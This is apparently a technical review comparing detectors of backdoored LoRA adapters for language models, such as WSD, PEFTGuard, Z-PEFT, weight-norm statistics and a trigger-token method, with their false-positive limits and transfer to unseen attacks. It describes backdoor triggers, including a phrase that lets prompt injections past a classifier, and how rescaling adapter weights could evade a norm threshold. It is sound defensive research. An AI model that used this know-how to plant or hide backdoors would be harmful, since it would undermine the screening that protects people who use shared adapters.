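| 3 | 16 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 16 | 0.07 |
| 21 | 8 | 0.61 |
| 21 | 16 | 0.79 |
| 21 | 32 | 0.75 |
| 27 | 16 | 0.74 |

The scores are relative, so 0.07 means only that layer 9 was close to the worst setting tested, and detection may still work there. Rank matters much less than layer. This weakens the first version's claim that at rank 32 a backdoor would blend into the noise of fine-tuning and could escape detection.

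Training at one layer probably makes detection easier. When an adapter can change only four matrices, both the advertised task and the backdoor have to fit into those four, and the screener knows where to look. If the same backdoor were spread over 28 layers, the part in layer 21 could be much fainter. People commonly train adapters across every layer, as Lelle did and as Sun and colleagues did for most of PADBench, and WSD's perfect scores don't show how well it would do on such adapters.

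The training data are a second concern. The clean adapters were trained on eight datasets, including general instructions, school mathematics, reading comprehension and programming. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues describe the triggers and the poisoning rates, which rotate between 1%, 3% and 5%, but they don't say which datasets they poisoned. If the poisoned adapters were all trained on one of the eight, or on other data, WSD could score well by detecting the dataset instead of the poison. The safest design is to train a clean and a poisoned adapter on each sample of data, so that the two differ only in the poison.

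There are also only two kinds of trigger, a rare token and a contextual phrase, and the test adapters have the same triggers as the calibration adapters. The test therefore measures how well WSD detects new adapters with the same attacks it was calibrated on.

A test on 50 clean adapters can't establish a low false-positive rate. If a detector wrongly flags a fraction p of clean adapters, the chance that it flags none of n clean adapters is (1 − p)ⁿ. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5.8% would therefore flag none of the 50 about 5% of the time.

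The tests on all three base models together included 150 clean adapters and produced no false alarms. This lowers the upper bound on the false-alarm rate to 2%, but only for the average of the three detectors, since each has its own weights and threshold. Lowering the bound for a single detector to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean adapters with no false alarms. These bounds apply only to clean adapters made in the same way as those tested.

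### Lelle's norm statistic

Lelle measured the RFC 8472 adapters, which are prompt-injection classifiers that let an attack through when it cites that internet standard. Each adapter modifies seven projections in each of the 28 layers of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, for a total of 196 updates, or modules. For each module, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of BA by the square root of the number of entries. This gives the root-mean-square entry, the typical size of a single weight change, which can be compared fairly between matrices of different shapes.

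Lelle also calculated the spectral entropy of each module, its participation ratio (another estimate of how many directions the update effectively uses), and the logarithm of the ratio of B's norm to A's. Taking averages, maxima, minima and standard deviations over groups of modules gave 19 candidate statistics. Lelle then checked how well each ranked 30 poisoned adapters above 4 clean ones.

| Statistic | AUC | In poisoned adapters |
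|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of normalised norms, all modules | 1.000 | higher |
| Mean normalised norm, MLP modules | 0.992 | higher |
| Mean attention norm divided by mean MLP norm | 0.992 | lower |
| Mean normalised norm, all modules | 0.983 | higher |
| Mean entropy, MLP modules | 0.917 | lower |
| Mean normalised norm, attention modules | 0.900 | higher |
| Mean log-ratio of B's norm to A's | 0.867 | higher |
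| Mean entropy, all modules | 0.808 | lower |
| Mean participation ratio, all modules | 0.775 | lower |
| Concentration features | 0.52–0.64 | mixed |

The best statistic is the standard deviation of the 196 normalised norms, which measures how unevenly the adapter spreads its changes over the model. It takes less than a second to calculate on an ordinary processor.

The differences behind these scores are small. On average, poisoning increased the norms of the gate, up and down projections by 2.9%, 2.6% and 1.9%, and those of the four attention projections by 0.4% to 1.4%. The gate and up projections already had the largest norms in clean adapters, so their extra growth widens the gap between modules and raises the standard deviation. But the average norms for the seven projections account for only about a fifth of the increase in variance. The rest must come from differences between layers,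 which a detector that reads only one layer can't measure.

### What four clean adapters can show

The AUC of 1.000 is almost certainly not luck, even though Lelle had only four clean adapters and tried 19 statistics. If a statistic had nothing to do with poisoning, the four clean adapters would be equally likely to occupy any four of the 34 places in the ranking. Only two of the 46,376 possible sets of four places are the top four and the bottom four, so the chance that any of 19 such statistics would separate the groups perfectly is below one in a thousand. This calculation treats the adapters as independent, which isn't quite true because the 30 poisoned ones come from only three random seeds. Lelle also trained three clean and three poisoned adapters at each of ranks 8 and 32, and the same statistic separated them perfectly at both ranks.

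So the difference between the groups is real, but the false-positive rate is almost unknown. Zero false alarms on four clean adapters is compatible with a true rate of up to 53%. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 5.8% for zero false alarms on 50 clean adapters.

Lelle's threshold adds to the problem because, as in the probing test, it is the highest value among the four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter trained the same way would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding it, since each of the five is equally likely to score highest. The expected false-positive rate for new adapters is therefore about 20%, even though the measured rate is zero.

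The clean adapters range from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned ones from 1.062 to 1.119, in units of 10⁻⁴. The gap between the groups is 0.010, about a third of the clean adapters' spread of 0.028. Lelle describes the gap as about an order of magnitude relative to that spread, which doesn't match these numbers. The lowest poisoned value is only 1% above the highest clean one and 1.7 standard deviations above the clean average, so if a few more clean adapters were measured, some could easily fall among the poisoned ones.

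A threshold of 1.057, in the middle of the gap, would be somewhat safer than Lelle's and still flag all 30 poisoned adapters. It would need to be tested on new adapters, since the position of the gap comes from the same 34.

### Poison without a working backdoor

Lelle's data also contain evidence that the norm statistic isn't measuring the backdoor itself. Three adapters outside the group of 34 were trained on data containing 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples. Their backdoors don't work, yet all three score above the clean maximum of 1.052.

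| Poisoned examples | Attack success | Standard deviation of norms (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 1.043 |
| 3 | 0% | 1.060 |
| 5 | 0% | 1.101 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 1.113 |
| 15 | 31.1% | 1.079 |
| 20 | 72.8% | 1.085 |
| 25 | 100% | 1.111 |
| 50 | 100% | 1.133 |

The values for 0, 15 and 20 poisoned examples are averages over four adapters, except that the attack success rates for 15 and 20 are averages over three. The other values come from one adapter each. The statistic doesn't follow the strength of the backdoor. An adapter with 10 poisoned examples and no working backdoor scores slightly higher than one with 25 examples and a backdoor that works every time.

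Poisoned data may produce larger weight changes because they are harder to fit. The altered prompts are copies of injections that remain in the training set with the opposite label, so the model has to learn an exception. Other data that are hard to fit could have the same effect. Lelle could test this by training adapters on data with 25 added injection prompts that are mislabelled at random and have no trigger. If those adapters also exceeded the threshold, the statistic would be detecting contradictory labels rather than backdoors.

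PEFTGuard's results on AdaLoRA adapters raised the same doubt, because the detector flagged all of them even though their triggers rarely worked. If backdoors are defined by behaviour, Lelle's three failed attacks count as clean, and the norm statistic wrongly flags all three.

### Which statistics survive rescaling

Multiplying B by a number c and dividing A by c leaves ΔW unchanged, so all five of WSD's statistics and most of Lelle's stay the same. The exception is Lelle's log-ratio of B's norm to A's, which rises by 2 ln c. With c = 10, it rises by 4.6, although the adapter behaves as before.

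This log-ratio had an AUC of 0.867 in Lelle's experiment. It should be informative because B starts at zero, so the ratio partly reflects how far training has moved B. But it works only if nobody has rescaled the weights in the file.

Multiplying the whole update by c, for example by raising α, is a real change to the adapter. It affects the statistics differently:

| Statistic | B × c and A ÷ c | ΔW × c, by raising α |
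|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | unchanged | × c |
| Frobenius norm | unchanged | × c |
| Standard deviation of norms across modules | unchanged | × c |
| Share of the largest value | unchanged | unchanged |
| Spectral entropy | unchanged | unchanged |
| Kurtosis | unchanged | unchanged |
| Log-ratio of B's norm to A's | + 2 ln c | unchanged |

The last column holds only if the detector includes the scaling factor, which Lelle and the first version of WSD both leave out. The omission doesn't matter when comparing Lelle's rank-16 adapters, because they all have a factor of 1. But someone uploading an adapter to a public site could divide B by 4 and multiply α by 4. The adapter would behave identically, but the norm of BA would fall by 75%, far more than the 1% difference that Lelle's threshold depends on.

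### Concentration or size

The two studies use different terms but tested nearly the same quantity, so their results conflict directly. One of Lelle's concentration features is the largest singular value divided by the average singular value. This equals r times the largest value's share of the sum, so at a fixed rank the two measures put any set of updates in the same order. The first version of WSD gave the share its second-highest weight, but in Lelle's table the concentration features perform close to chance.

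Lelle overstates the case against concentration. Entropy and the participation ratio were both lower in the poisoned adapters, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues predicted, and entropy had an AUC of 0.917 in the MLP modules. With four clean adapters and 30 poisoned ones, the AUC of a useless statistic typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.16, so 0.917 is unlikely to be chance. The same variation means that an observed AUC of 0.64 can't rule out a moderately useful feature.

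Entropy can fall without any change in the largest singular value's share. For example, hypothetical updates with singular values (4, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 3, 2, 1) both have a largest-value share of 0.4, but the entropy is 1.33 in the first and 1.28 in the second, because the second spreads the remaining strength less evenly. Lelle's results are evidence against a single dominant direction in each module, but they are about what one would expect from a milder concentration, in which poisoning strengthens several directions a little.

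Several differences between the experiments could explain why the dominant direction seemed so much clearer in WSD's adapters. The most obvious is that WSD's adapters have less capacity, with four rank-16 updates (at most 64 directions) compared with 196 updates (up to 3,136 directions) in Lelle's. A smaller adapter may have to use a large part of one update for the trigger instead of spreading it across many. WSD also examines only attention projections, the modules where Lelle found the least growth.

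The clean adapters also learn different tasks. Lelle's learn to answer with one of two words, which may take only a few strong directions in the weight update, so adding a backdoor, a second simple rule, might not make the update look any simpler. WSD's learn to follow instructions, solve problems or write code, and a fixed response to a trigger could stand out more in those updates.

The attacker's chosen output also differs. Lelle's backdoor produces "BENIGN", which the adapter must already produce for half of its task, so the poison only has to redirect inputs to an existing answer. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained their adapters to output variants of "HACK", which ordinary training data would rarely require. Producing a new output probably requires a strong new direction in the weights.

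The proportion of poisoned data is a less likely explanation. Lelle's 30 adapters were each trained on 15 to 24 poisoned examples and 546 ordinary ones, so roughly 3% to 4% of the data was poisoned, which is within WSD's range of 1% to 5%.

The most troubling possibility is that WSD's clean and poisoned adapters differ in more than the poison. Lelle's two groups share a dataset, a task and all the training settings, and poisoning changed the average norms by less than 3%. In the worked example from the first version of WSD, the poisoned adapter's norm is nearly twice the clean average. That example is weak evidence because it contains impossible numbers. But if the real differences were anywhere near that large, a different dataset or a longer training run would be a more likely cause than a few per cent of poisoned data.

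Lelle's comparison is better controlled, but WSD's has more clean adapters, so neither is conclusive. Someone could resolve much of the question by training a few hundred pairs of adapters across all layers and projections, each pair on the same data with and without the poison, and calculating both sets of statistics for every adapter. Half of the pairs should have an attack that outputs a word the task already uses, and the other half an attack that outputs something new.

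## Tests on attacks, models and adapter types the detector has not seen

Matched pairs of clean and poisoned adapters would show what poisoning does to the weights, but whoever trains the pairs has to choose the triggers, and an attacker will probably use a different one. The tests described so far mostly avoid this problem. PEFTGuard, WSD and Lelle's norm statistic got their perfect scores on adapters with the same triggers, base model and training settings as the adapters used to train or calibrate them. Someone screening a download can't find out which attack the uploader used, if any, so they need to know how a detector scores on attacks missing from its training data.

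### How Z-PEFT describes an adapter

Pitzalis and colleagues designed Z-PEFT for this situation and compared it with PEFTGuard and WSD on the PADBench adapters in August 2026. Like WSD, Z-PEFT uses singular values, but it calculates them for many small parts of the adapter instead of one layer.

The parts are attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention block. Each head uses its own group of rows in the query and value matrices. Llama-2-7B has 32 heads per layer, so each head has 128 of the 4,096 rows. Multiplying only those rows of B by A gives the update for one head, and WSD's QR shortcut gives its singular values. If a backdoor works through two or three heads, it could change their singular values a lot while barely changing those of the whole matrix.

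Z-PEFT summarises each head's update in 16 numbers. Eight are the update's largest singular values. Three measure size: the sum of the singular values, the sum of their squares, and the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The other five measure concentration: the share of the largest value, the spectral entropy, the effective number of directions, the kurtosis of the singular values, and the stable rank. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. It is 66/64, or 1.03, for singular values of 8, 1 and 1, and 34/16, or 2.13, for 4, 3 and 3.

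Z-PEFT calculates these numbers for the query update, the value update and the sum of the two. For Llama-2-7B, this gives 32 layers × 32 heads × 3 updates × 16 numbers, or 49,152 per adapter. PEFTGuard's input is about 21,800 times as large, while WSD uses only five or 20 numbers. Z-PEFT's classifier is logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty is necessary because 49,152 coefficients could fit the labels of a few hundred training adapters in countless ways.

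Pitzalis and colleagues expect these summaries to help detect unfamiliar attacks because the summaries discard details of the raw weights that may be specific to one trigger.

### From one trigger to another

Their first test uses PADBench's AG News adapters. They train the detector on clean adapters and adapters with one kind of trigger, then test it on adapters with another kind. Sun and colleagues had already run this test with PEFTGuard.

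| Trigger in training | Trigger in test | Z-PEFT AUC | PEFTGuard AUC | PEFTGuard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | Rare strings | 0.829 | 0.851 | 54% |
| Fixed sentence | Sentence structure | 0.917 | 0.892 | 54% |
| Fixed sentence | Biblical style | 0.882 | 0.965 | 64% |
| Rare strings | Fixed sentence | 0.903 | 0.670 | 50% |
| Rare strings | Sentence structure | 0.776 | 0.722 | 50% |
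| Rare strings | Biblical style | 0.894 | 0.662 | 50% |
| Sentence structure | Fixed sentence | 0.880 | 0.845 | 61% |
| Sentence structure | Rare strings | 0.601 | 0.828 | 57% |
| Sentence structure | Biblical style | 0.959 | 0.986 | 95% |
| Biblical style | Fixed sentence | 0.952 | 0.718 | 50% |
| Biblical style | Rare strings | 0.872 | 0.795 | 50% |
| Biblical style | Sentence structure | 0.996 | 0.849 | 50% |
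| Average | | 0.872 | 0.815 | 57% |

The PEFTGuard columns follow Sun and colleagues' table. Pitzalis and colleagues appear to have copied the AUCs from it with the training and test triggers swapped. The swap doesn't affect the averages, and Z-PEFT has the higher AUC in eight of the 12 pairs either way.

Both detectors clearly pick up something the attacks share, but the results are uneven. After training on the biblical style, Z-PEFT averages 0.940 on the other three triggers and PEFTGuard averages 0.787. PEFTGuard does best after training on the fixed sentence, averaging 0.903. No single trigger is best for training both detectors, and a screener could not know in advance which one to use.

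WSD averages an AUC of 0.479, slightly worse than guessing. It did little better when the training and test triggers matched, with AUCs of 0.45 for rare strings, 0.41 for sentence structure and 0.64 for the biblical style, so transfer isn't really the problem here. Pitzalis and colleagues used the five-feature version, which reads only layer 21, while these adapters spread their changes over 32 layers. The poor result would be expected if a backdoor leaves only a faint trace in any single layer. The 20-feature version might do better, but PADBench contains only query and value updates, which would supply just ten of its features.

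The attacks in this test are also less varied than those a real screener would face. All four use the same news dataset (AG News), target answer, poisoning rate, base model and rank, and differ only in the trigger. The clean adapters come from the same dataset and training process as those in the training set. A detector that learned what clean AG News adapters look like and flagged everything else would do very well in this test, but on a public site it would flag nearly every adapter.

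### A good ranking with a useless threshold

PEFTGuard's accuracy is exactly 50% in six of the 12 pairs, although its AUC in those pairs ranges from 0.662 to 0.849. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the detector's threshold.

Suppose clean adapters score between 0.01 and 0.05, backdoored adapters with the familiar trigger score above 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. If backdoored adapters with a new trigger score between 0.04 and 0.30, most of them rank above the clean ones but all fall below the threshold. The detector then labels every adapter clean, and its accuracy is 50% because half of the adapters are clean. This very probably happened to PEFTGuard, because it classified clean AG News adapters almost perfectly in the same-trigger tests. If so, it detected none of the backdoored adapters in those six pairs.

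A screener could lower the threshold without knowing the attack, for example to the score that only 1% of clean adapters exceed. How many backdoored adapters this would catch depends on how the scores are distributed. If the scores of clean and backdoored adapters follow normal distributions with the same variance, an AUC of 0.872 corresponds to a recall of about 24% at a 1% false-positive rate, and an AUC of 0.815 to about 15%.

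Pitzalis and colleagues avoid the threshold problem by flagging the n adapters with the highest scores, where n is the true number of backdoored adapters in the test. They do this to measure how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from clean ones, but they say that a user, who wouldn't know n, wouldn't get the same accuracy. Z-PEFT's accuracy figures therefore can't be compared with PEFTGuard's, so the table above omits them.

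### Training on several attacks

A screener can train a detector on more than one known attack. Pitzalis and colleagues also trained each detector on three of the AG News triggers and tested it on the fourth. Sun and colleagues ran a similar experiment earlier, with a modified training recipe for PEFTGuard. The table gives the AUC on the held-out trigger.

| Held-out trigger | Z-PEFT | PEFTGuard, 24-hour limit | PEFTGuard, modified recipe | WSD |
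|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sentence | 0.949 | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.366 |
| Rare strings | 0.926 | 0.822 | 0.946 | 0.445 |
| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| Average | 0.943 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.468 |

Z-PEFT averages 0.943 when trained on a mix of attacks, almost the same as the 0.945 it gets with the best single training trigger for each test. Mixing the attacks removes the need to know which trigger is best. Under the same bell-curve assumption, 0.943 corresponds to a recall of about 46% at a 1% false-positive rate.

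Pitzalis and colleagues cut PEFTGuard's training short at 24 hours, which makes Z-PEFT's lead over it in this test less convincing. For every held-out trigger, the resulting PEFTGuard detector scored below the best one trained on just one attack, which suggests that it needed more training.

The modified recipe has a slightly higher average than Z-PEFT. Sun and colleagues added a contrastive loss, which trains the classifier to give adapters with the same label similar internal representations and adapters with different labels dissimilar ones. They then trained three classifiers on the same data and averaged their parameters. Accuracy on the held-out trigger was between 90% and 95%, so the threshold worked too. On the fixed sentence, accuracy was 93%, compared with at most 61% after training on a single attack. Since they changed the number of attacks, the loss and the averaging together,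 it isn't clear how much each contributed. Accuracy on the triggers in the training set was slightly lower, falling to 93% at worst, whereas classifiers trained on one AG News trigger got at least 98% on that trigger.

### Mixing datasets, variants and ranks

A single detector for a public site would have to handle many tasks as well as many triggers. Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on a mixture of PADBench's Llama-2-7B adapters. The mixture covered four groups of datasets, six kinds of attack, five LoRA variants and ranks from 8 to 2,048. They then left out one setting at a time.

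| Held-out setting | AUC |
|---|---|
| AG News, fixed sentence | 0.936 |
| AG News, rare strings | 0.941 |
| AG News, sentence structure | 0.878 |
| AG News, biblical style | 0.998 |
| toxic-backdoors-alpaca | 0.635 |
| toxic-backdoors-hard at rank 256 | 0.887 |

The AUC of 0.635 is probably the best guide to how Z-PEFT would do on a really unfamiliar attack. The training mixture included toxic-backdoors-hard, which has a different trigger but also produces toxic text, so the training data already covered the harmful behaviour. Under the bell-curve assumption, that AUC would mean a recall of about 3% at a 1% false-positive rate.

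Z-PEFT scores 1.000 on these adapters when its training set includes similar ones, so they aren't inherently difficult. Pitzalis and colleagues attribute the drop to the different style of attack. Unfamiliar clean adapters could also contribute, if the detector treats a change in the adapters' training data as a sign of poisoning.

The result for toxic-backdoors-hard suggests that training on a broad mixture can make the detector worse on a single dataset. When Pitzalis and colleagues trained Z-PEFT on that dataset alone, using all ranks except 256, it scored 0.9999 at rank 256. With the full mixture it scored 0.887, even though the training set still included the same attack at other ranks. A linear classifier has only one coefficient per feature, so if a higher value of a feature indicates poisoning in one dataset and a clean adapter in another, no single coefficient fits both.

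Pitzalis and colleagues also measured how much each feature contributed to Z-PEFT's classifications. The concentration measures contributed most, while the norms and individual singular values generally contributed less. This favours Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' account of backdoored updates over Lelle's, at least for the attention updates in PADBench. It isn't strong evidence, because a feature can be useful to a classifier for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The most useful features varied by attack and adapter type. For example, detecting rare-string attacks depended mainly on the share of the largest singular value and on kurtosis, while detecting backdoors in AdaLoRA adapters depended on stable rank.

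### Changes of rank

PADBench has toxic-backdoors-hard adapters at nine ranks, all for Llama-2-7B. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard at rank 256 and tested it at the other eight. Its accuracy was at least 98.7% up to rank 1,024 and 96% at rank 2,048. Z-PEFT was trained on every rank except the one being tested. Its AUC was at least 0.98 up to rank 1,024 and 0.96 at rank 2,048.

Lelle's norm statistic, the standard deviation of the normalised norms across modules, works at ranks 8, 16 and 32, but its values shift so much with rank that no single threshold works for all three. The results below are for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using the rank 16 threshold of 10.52.

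| Rank | Clean (× 10⁻⁵) | Poisoned (× 10⁻⁵) | Clean flagged | Poisoned flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The clean values rise by about 20% from rank 16 to rank 32, while the clean and poisoned groups differ by only 1% at rank 16. Including the scaling factor wouldn't help, because the clean values would then fall as rank increases, by a larger proportion than they now rise. Lelle kept α at 16, so the factor is 2 at rank 8 and 0.5 at rank 32, which would make the clean values roughly 16 and 6.3.

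Lelle recommends reading an adapter's rank from its configuration file and using a separate threshold for each rank. This is practical, but somebody has to train clean adapters at every rank that people use.

### AdaLoRA reverses the ranking

Detectors transfer well to most LoRA variants. After training on plain LoRA adapters, PEFTGuard was at least 99% accurate on QLoRA, LoRA+ and DoRA. Z-PEFT's AUC was at least 0.99 when Pitzalis and colleagues held out plain LoRA or any of these three. These results are unsurprising for QLoRA and LoRA+, because they change how the adapter is trained but still produce an ordinary pair of matrices B and A.

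AdaLoRA is an exception. When PEFTGuard was trained on plain LoRA and tested on AdaLoRA, its accuracy was 50% and its AUC was 0.000, so every clean adapter scored higher than every backdoored one. Z-PEFT's AUC was 0.263 when AdaLoRA was the held-out variant. Both detectors are nearly perfect when their training set includes AdaLoRA adapters, so clean and backdoored AdaLoRA adapters do differ, but in the opposite direction from the one the detectors learned on other variants.

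A reversed ranking is worse for a screener than a random one, because the detector scores backdoored adapters as more likely to be clean than the clean ones. Inverting the scores would fix PEFTGuard completely, but the screener would need labelled AdaLoRA adapters to know to invert them.

Sun and colleagues and Pitzalis and colleagues both suspect that the reversal happens because AdaLoRA changes the rank of individual updates during training. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. But the reversal shows that what the detectors learned from plain LoRA isn't a general property of poisoned adapters. It may be a side effect of training on poisoned data with a particular method.

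### A different base model

Lelle repeated the RFC 8472 experiment on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, with four clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The norm statistic's AUC fell from 1.000 to 0.645. None of the other 18 statistics had an AUC above 0.697, and the best of them detected only nine of the 19 poisoned adapters when its threshold was set to flag no clean ones.

The main cause seems to be random variation between training runs. On the 7B model, adapters trained with random seed 1 score between 5.73 and 6.00 (× 10⁻⁵), whether clean or poisoned, and those trained with seed 42 score between 6.23 and 6.42, so a clean adapter with seed 42 scores higher than any poisoned adapter with seed 1. Poisoning changes the score by an average of about a quarter of the clean adapters' standard deviation, compared with about four standard deviations on the 1.5B model.

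The comparison between the two models is imperfect because their poisoned adapters had different numbers of poisoned examples. On the 7B model, 12 of the 19 had ten or fewer, while the 30 on the 1.5B model had between 15 and 24. Having fewer poisoned examples could explain part of the drop but not all of it, because the 7B adapters with 15 poisoned examples average 6.13, the same as the clean ones, even though their backdoors work 96% of the time.

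On Llama 3.2 1B, the standard deviation of the norms was again close to useless, with an AUC of 0.556, but the average norm perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With groups this small, a useless statistic would rank all three poisoned adapters highest by chance one time in 20, and Lelle tried several statistics. The average norm is still a more credible candidate than most, since its AUC was 0.983 on the small Qwen model, but its AUC on the 7B model was only 0.684.

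WSD's results on three base models also don't show transfer from one to another, because Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each. The most informative kind of feature was the share of the largest singular value on Qwen, kurtosis on Llama and entropy on Gemma. When they scored individual features, they ignored whether each was higher or lower in poisoned adapters, because that can change from one model to another. A detector that relied on a feature that changes in this way could rank poisoned adapters below clean ones on a new base model, as PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT did on AdaLoRA adapters.

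They also compared 2,104 adapters for the three models, using the five WSD statistics averaged over each adapter. Cosine similarity, which is 1 when two adapters' statistics point in the same direction and negative when they point in opposing directions, averaged 0.322 for adapters of the same model and −0.154 for adapters of different models. The base model affected the statistics more than poisoning did. Poisoning shifted them consistently within each model family, but poisoned adapters from all three families did not cluster in a shared region of the feature space.

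Z-PEFT's AUCs of 0.991 to 1.000 on five base models likewise come from tests on base models also used in training. The number of Z-PEFT features depends on the number of layers and heads, so a detector trained on Llama-2-7B adapters can't process Llama-2-13B adapters unless someone converts the features to a common size.

### Learning only from clean models

A detector that needs no backdoored examples doesn't have to transfer from one attack to another. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes such a detector for models with fully fine-tuned layers. It looks for the trigger itself among the tokens (the words and word pieces that a language model processes).

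For each token, the method multiplies the weight change ΔW in each of several early layers by the vector that normally represents the token at that layer. The length of the result measures how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. The vectors come from running the trusted base model, so the suspect model never runs. These lengths are of little use on their own, because two unrelated clean models rank the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates how many standard deviations each token's length is above its average in a small set of clean models, and reports the token with the highest score.

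Khilar fixed the procedure before running the main tests. In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, made with six trigger phrases, the reported token was part of the trigger. For the phrase "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger". Khilar had already used two of the six phrases in choosing which layers to read, so they weren't entirely new to the method.

The clean models don't need to share the suspect's task, but differences in training settings can cause false alarms. In one test, the method flagged two of six clean models trained with different settings. After Khilar rescaled each model's weight changes to a typical size, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoor. Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

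Khilar tested only full fine-tuning, so it isn't known whether this method would work on LoRA adapters. The calculation is possible, because a LoRA file supplies ΔW directly. The two models in the main result each have fewer than 500 million parameters, and the method may not work on larger ones, since Lelle's signal was lost at 7 billion.

The refusal direction is a pattern in a model's internal activity associated with declining a request, and measuring it requires running the model. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) reports that on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, backdoored adapters from five attacks all moved this direction further from the base model's than a clean adapter did. The comparison included only one clean adapter, so it's hard to know how unusual such a shift is. Ordinary training on medical or violent text might also change how a model refuses.

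### What reference adapters must match

These results make some requirements for reference adapters fairly clear and leave others open.

| Property | Should the references match it? | Can the screener find it out? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes | Usually, from the configuration file |
| LoRA variant | Yes for AdaLoRA; less important for the others tested | AdaLoRA files contain an extra set of scaling values |
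| Rank | Yes for norm thresholds; less important for PEFTGuard and Z-PEFT | Yes, from the configuration file |
| Layers and projections | Probably | Yes, from the matrices in the file |
| Learning rate and training length | Probably, unless rescaling corrects for them | No |
| Task and training data | Unclear for adapters | Only from the uploader's description |
| Random seed | Can't be matched | No |
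| Trigger and target behaviour | Can't be matched | No |

A hosting site could sort adapters by the properties it can read from the files and keep a separate reference set for each common combination. Within each set, the properties it can't read should vary as widely as possible. The backdoored adapters should have many kinds of trigger and target behaviour, since training on three triggers was more reliable than training on one. The clean adapters should cover many tasks, training settings and seeds, so that the detector doesn't flag harmless adapters just because they are unfamiliar.

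PADBench covers backdoored adapters better than clean ones. The most useful addition would be several hundred ordinary adapters for a single base model, taken from public sites. A few might contain real backdoors, but the share a detector flags would still give a rough upper limit on its false-positive rate outside the laboratory.

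## Why backdoor training might mark the weights

The concentration hypothesis is the main candidate explanation for why poisoned training would leave a recognisable mark on the weights. A backdoor is a simple rule, "if the trigger is present, give this response", that has to override whatever the model would otherwise do. Training should therefore write the rule strongly into a few directions of ΔW, whereas an ordinary task needs many smaller adjustments.

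Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built WSD on this idea. They draw it mainly from a 2018 study of activations (the numbers that pass between a network's layers) and a 2026 study of backdoors in base models. Neither study measured the weights of a backdoored adapter.

### How one rule could produce one strong direction

A simplified calculation shows why the hypothesis is plausible. For a single training example, gradient descent changes a weight matrix by a multiple of g xᵀ, where x is the layer's input and g is the direction in which the layer's output should move to reduce the error. Suppose each of n poisoned examples has the input t + z, where t comes from the trigger and z from the rest of the text, and that they all need the same push g towards the attacker's answer. Their changes add up to

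g (nt + z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)ᵀ

The summed weight update from n poisoned examples is a single component of a singular value decomposition, with output direction g. The trigger part of its input direction grows in proportion to n. If the other parts vary randomly around zero, their sum grows only with the square root of n. With 25 poisoned examples, the trigger part is 25 times as large as in one example, while the rest is only about five times as large.

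But the calculation applies to any keyword rule, including a harmless one. Ordinary examples also have a lot in common (in the RFC 8472 experiment, each ends in one of two answers), so they can produce strong directions too. The push g also shrinks as the model learns the rule. So a backdoor can plausibly leave a strong direction, but not necessarily a stronger one than the advertised task leaves.

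### Spectral signatures in activations

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) studies how to find poisoned images in a training set. It assumes that the defender has the data and trains the network. The researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per class. They added images from one class with a small mark and the label of another class, such as marked planes labelled "bird".

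The method first trains a network on the poisoned data. For each class, it records each image's activations at a late layer, subtracts the class average, and finds the direction in which the activations vary most. It scores each image by the square of its position along that direction, removes the images with the highest scores, and trains a new network on the rest.

This works because two groups with different averages create extra variation along the line between them. If a fraction ε of the images are poisoned and m is the difference between the two groups' average activations, the covariance matrix of the whole class is

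(1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poisoned + ε(1 − ε) m mᵀ

The last term has a single direction, m. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if the squared length of m is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. At ε = 5%, this guarantee applies when the averages are at least about 11 standard deviations apart, but the method may also work with smaller gaps.

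When Tran and colleagues added marked images of cars to the "cat" class, the largest singular value of the activations rose by 85% and the second largest by 16%. In the eight attacks in their main results, when poisoned images made up 10% of the class, their method removed all but at most seven of the 500 poisoned images, and the retrained network no longer responded to the mark. The method failed when applied to raw pixels instead of activations. They argue that training amplifies the mark because it is a strong clue to the label.

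The signature isn't universal even in activations. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack whose poisoned images have activations close to those of the target class. The researchers ran the defence on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and specified which class to examine. It flagged 135 images, but for most pairs of classes none of these were poisoned. Later work has extended the method to other kinds of model, including models of program code in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), but it still examines representations of the training data.

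### From activations to weights

The singular values in the CIFAR-10 experiment measure how training examples differ within one model, while those of ΔW measure how much fine-tuning changed a layer's response. Someone screening an adapter can't compute the first kind because they don't have the training examples.

A strong signature in activations also doesn't require a strong direction in ΔW. Prompts that begin with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" probably form a separate group in the activations of the unmodified base model, where ΔW is zero, because they share a phrase. An adapter might then need only a small change to connect that group to a new answer. It could also spread the change over many layers, so that each update looks ordinary but the effect is large by the last layer. Conversely, ΔW can have one dominant direction that every input activates, such as one that pushes the model towards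 single-word answers.

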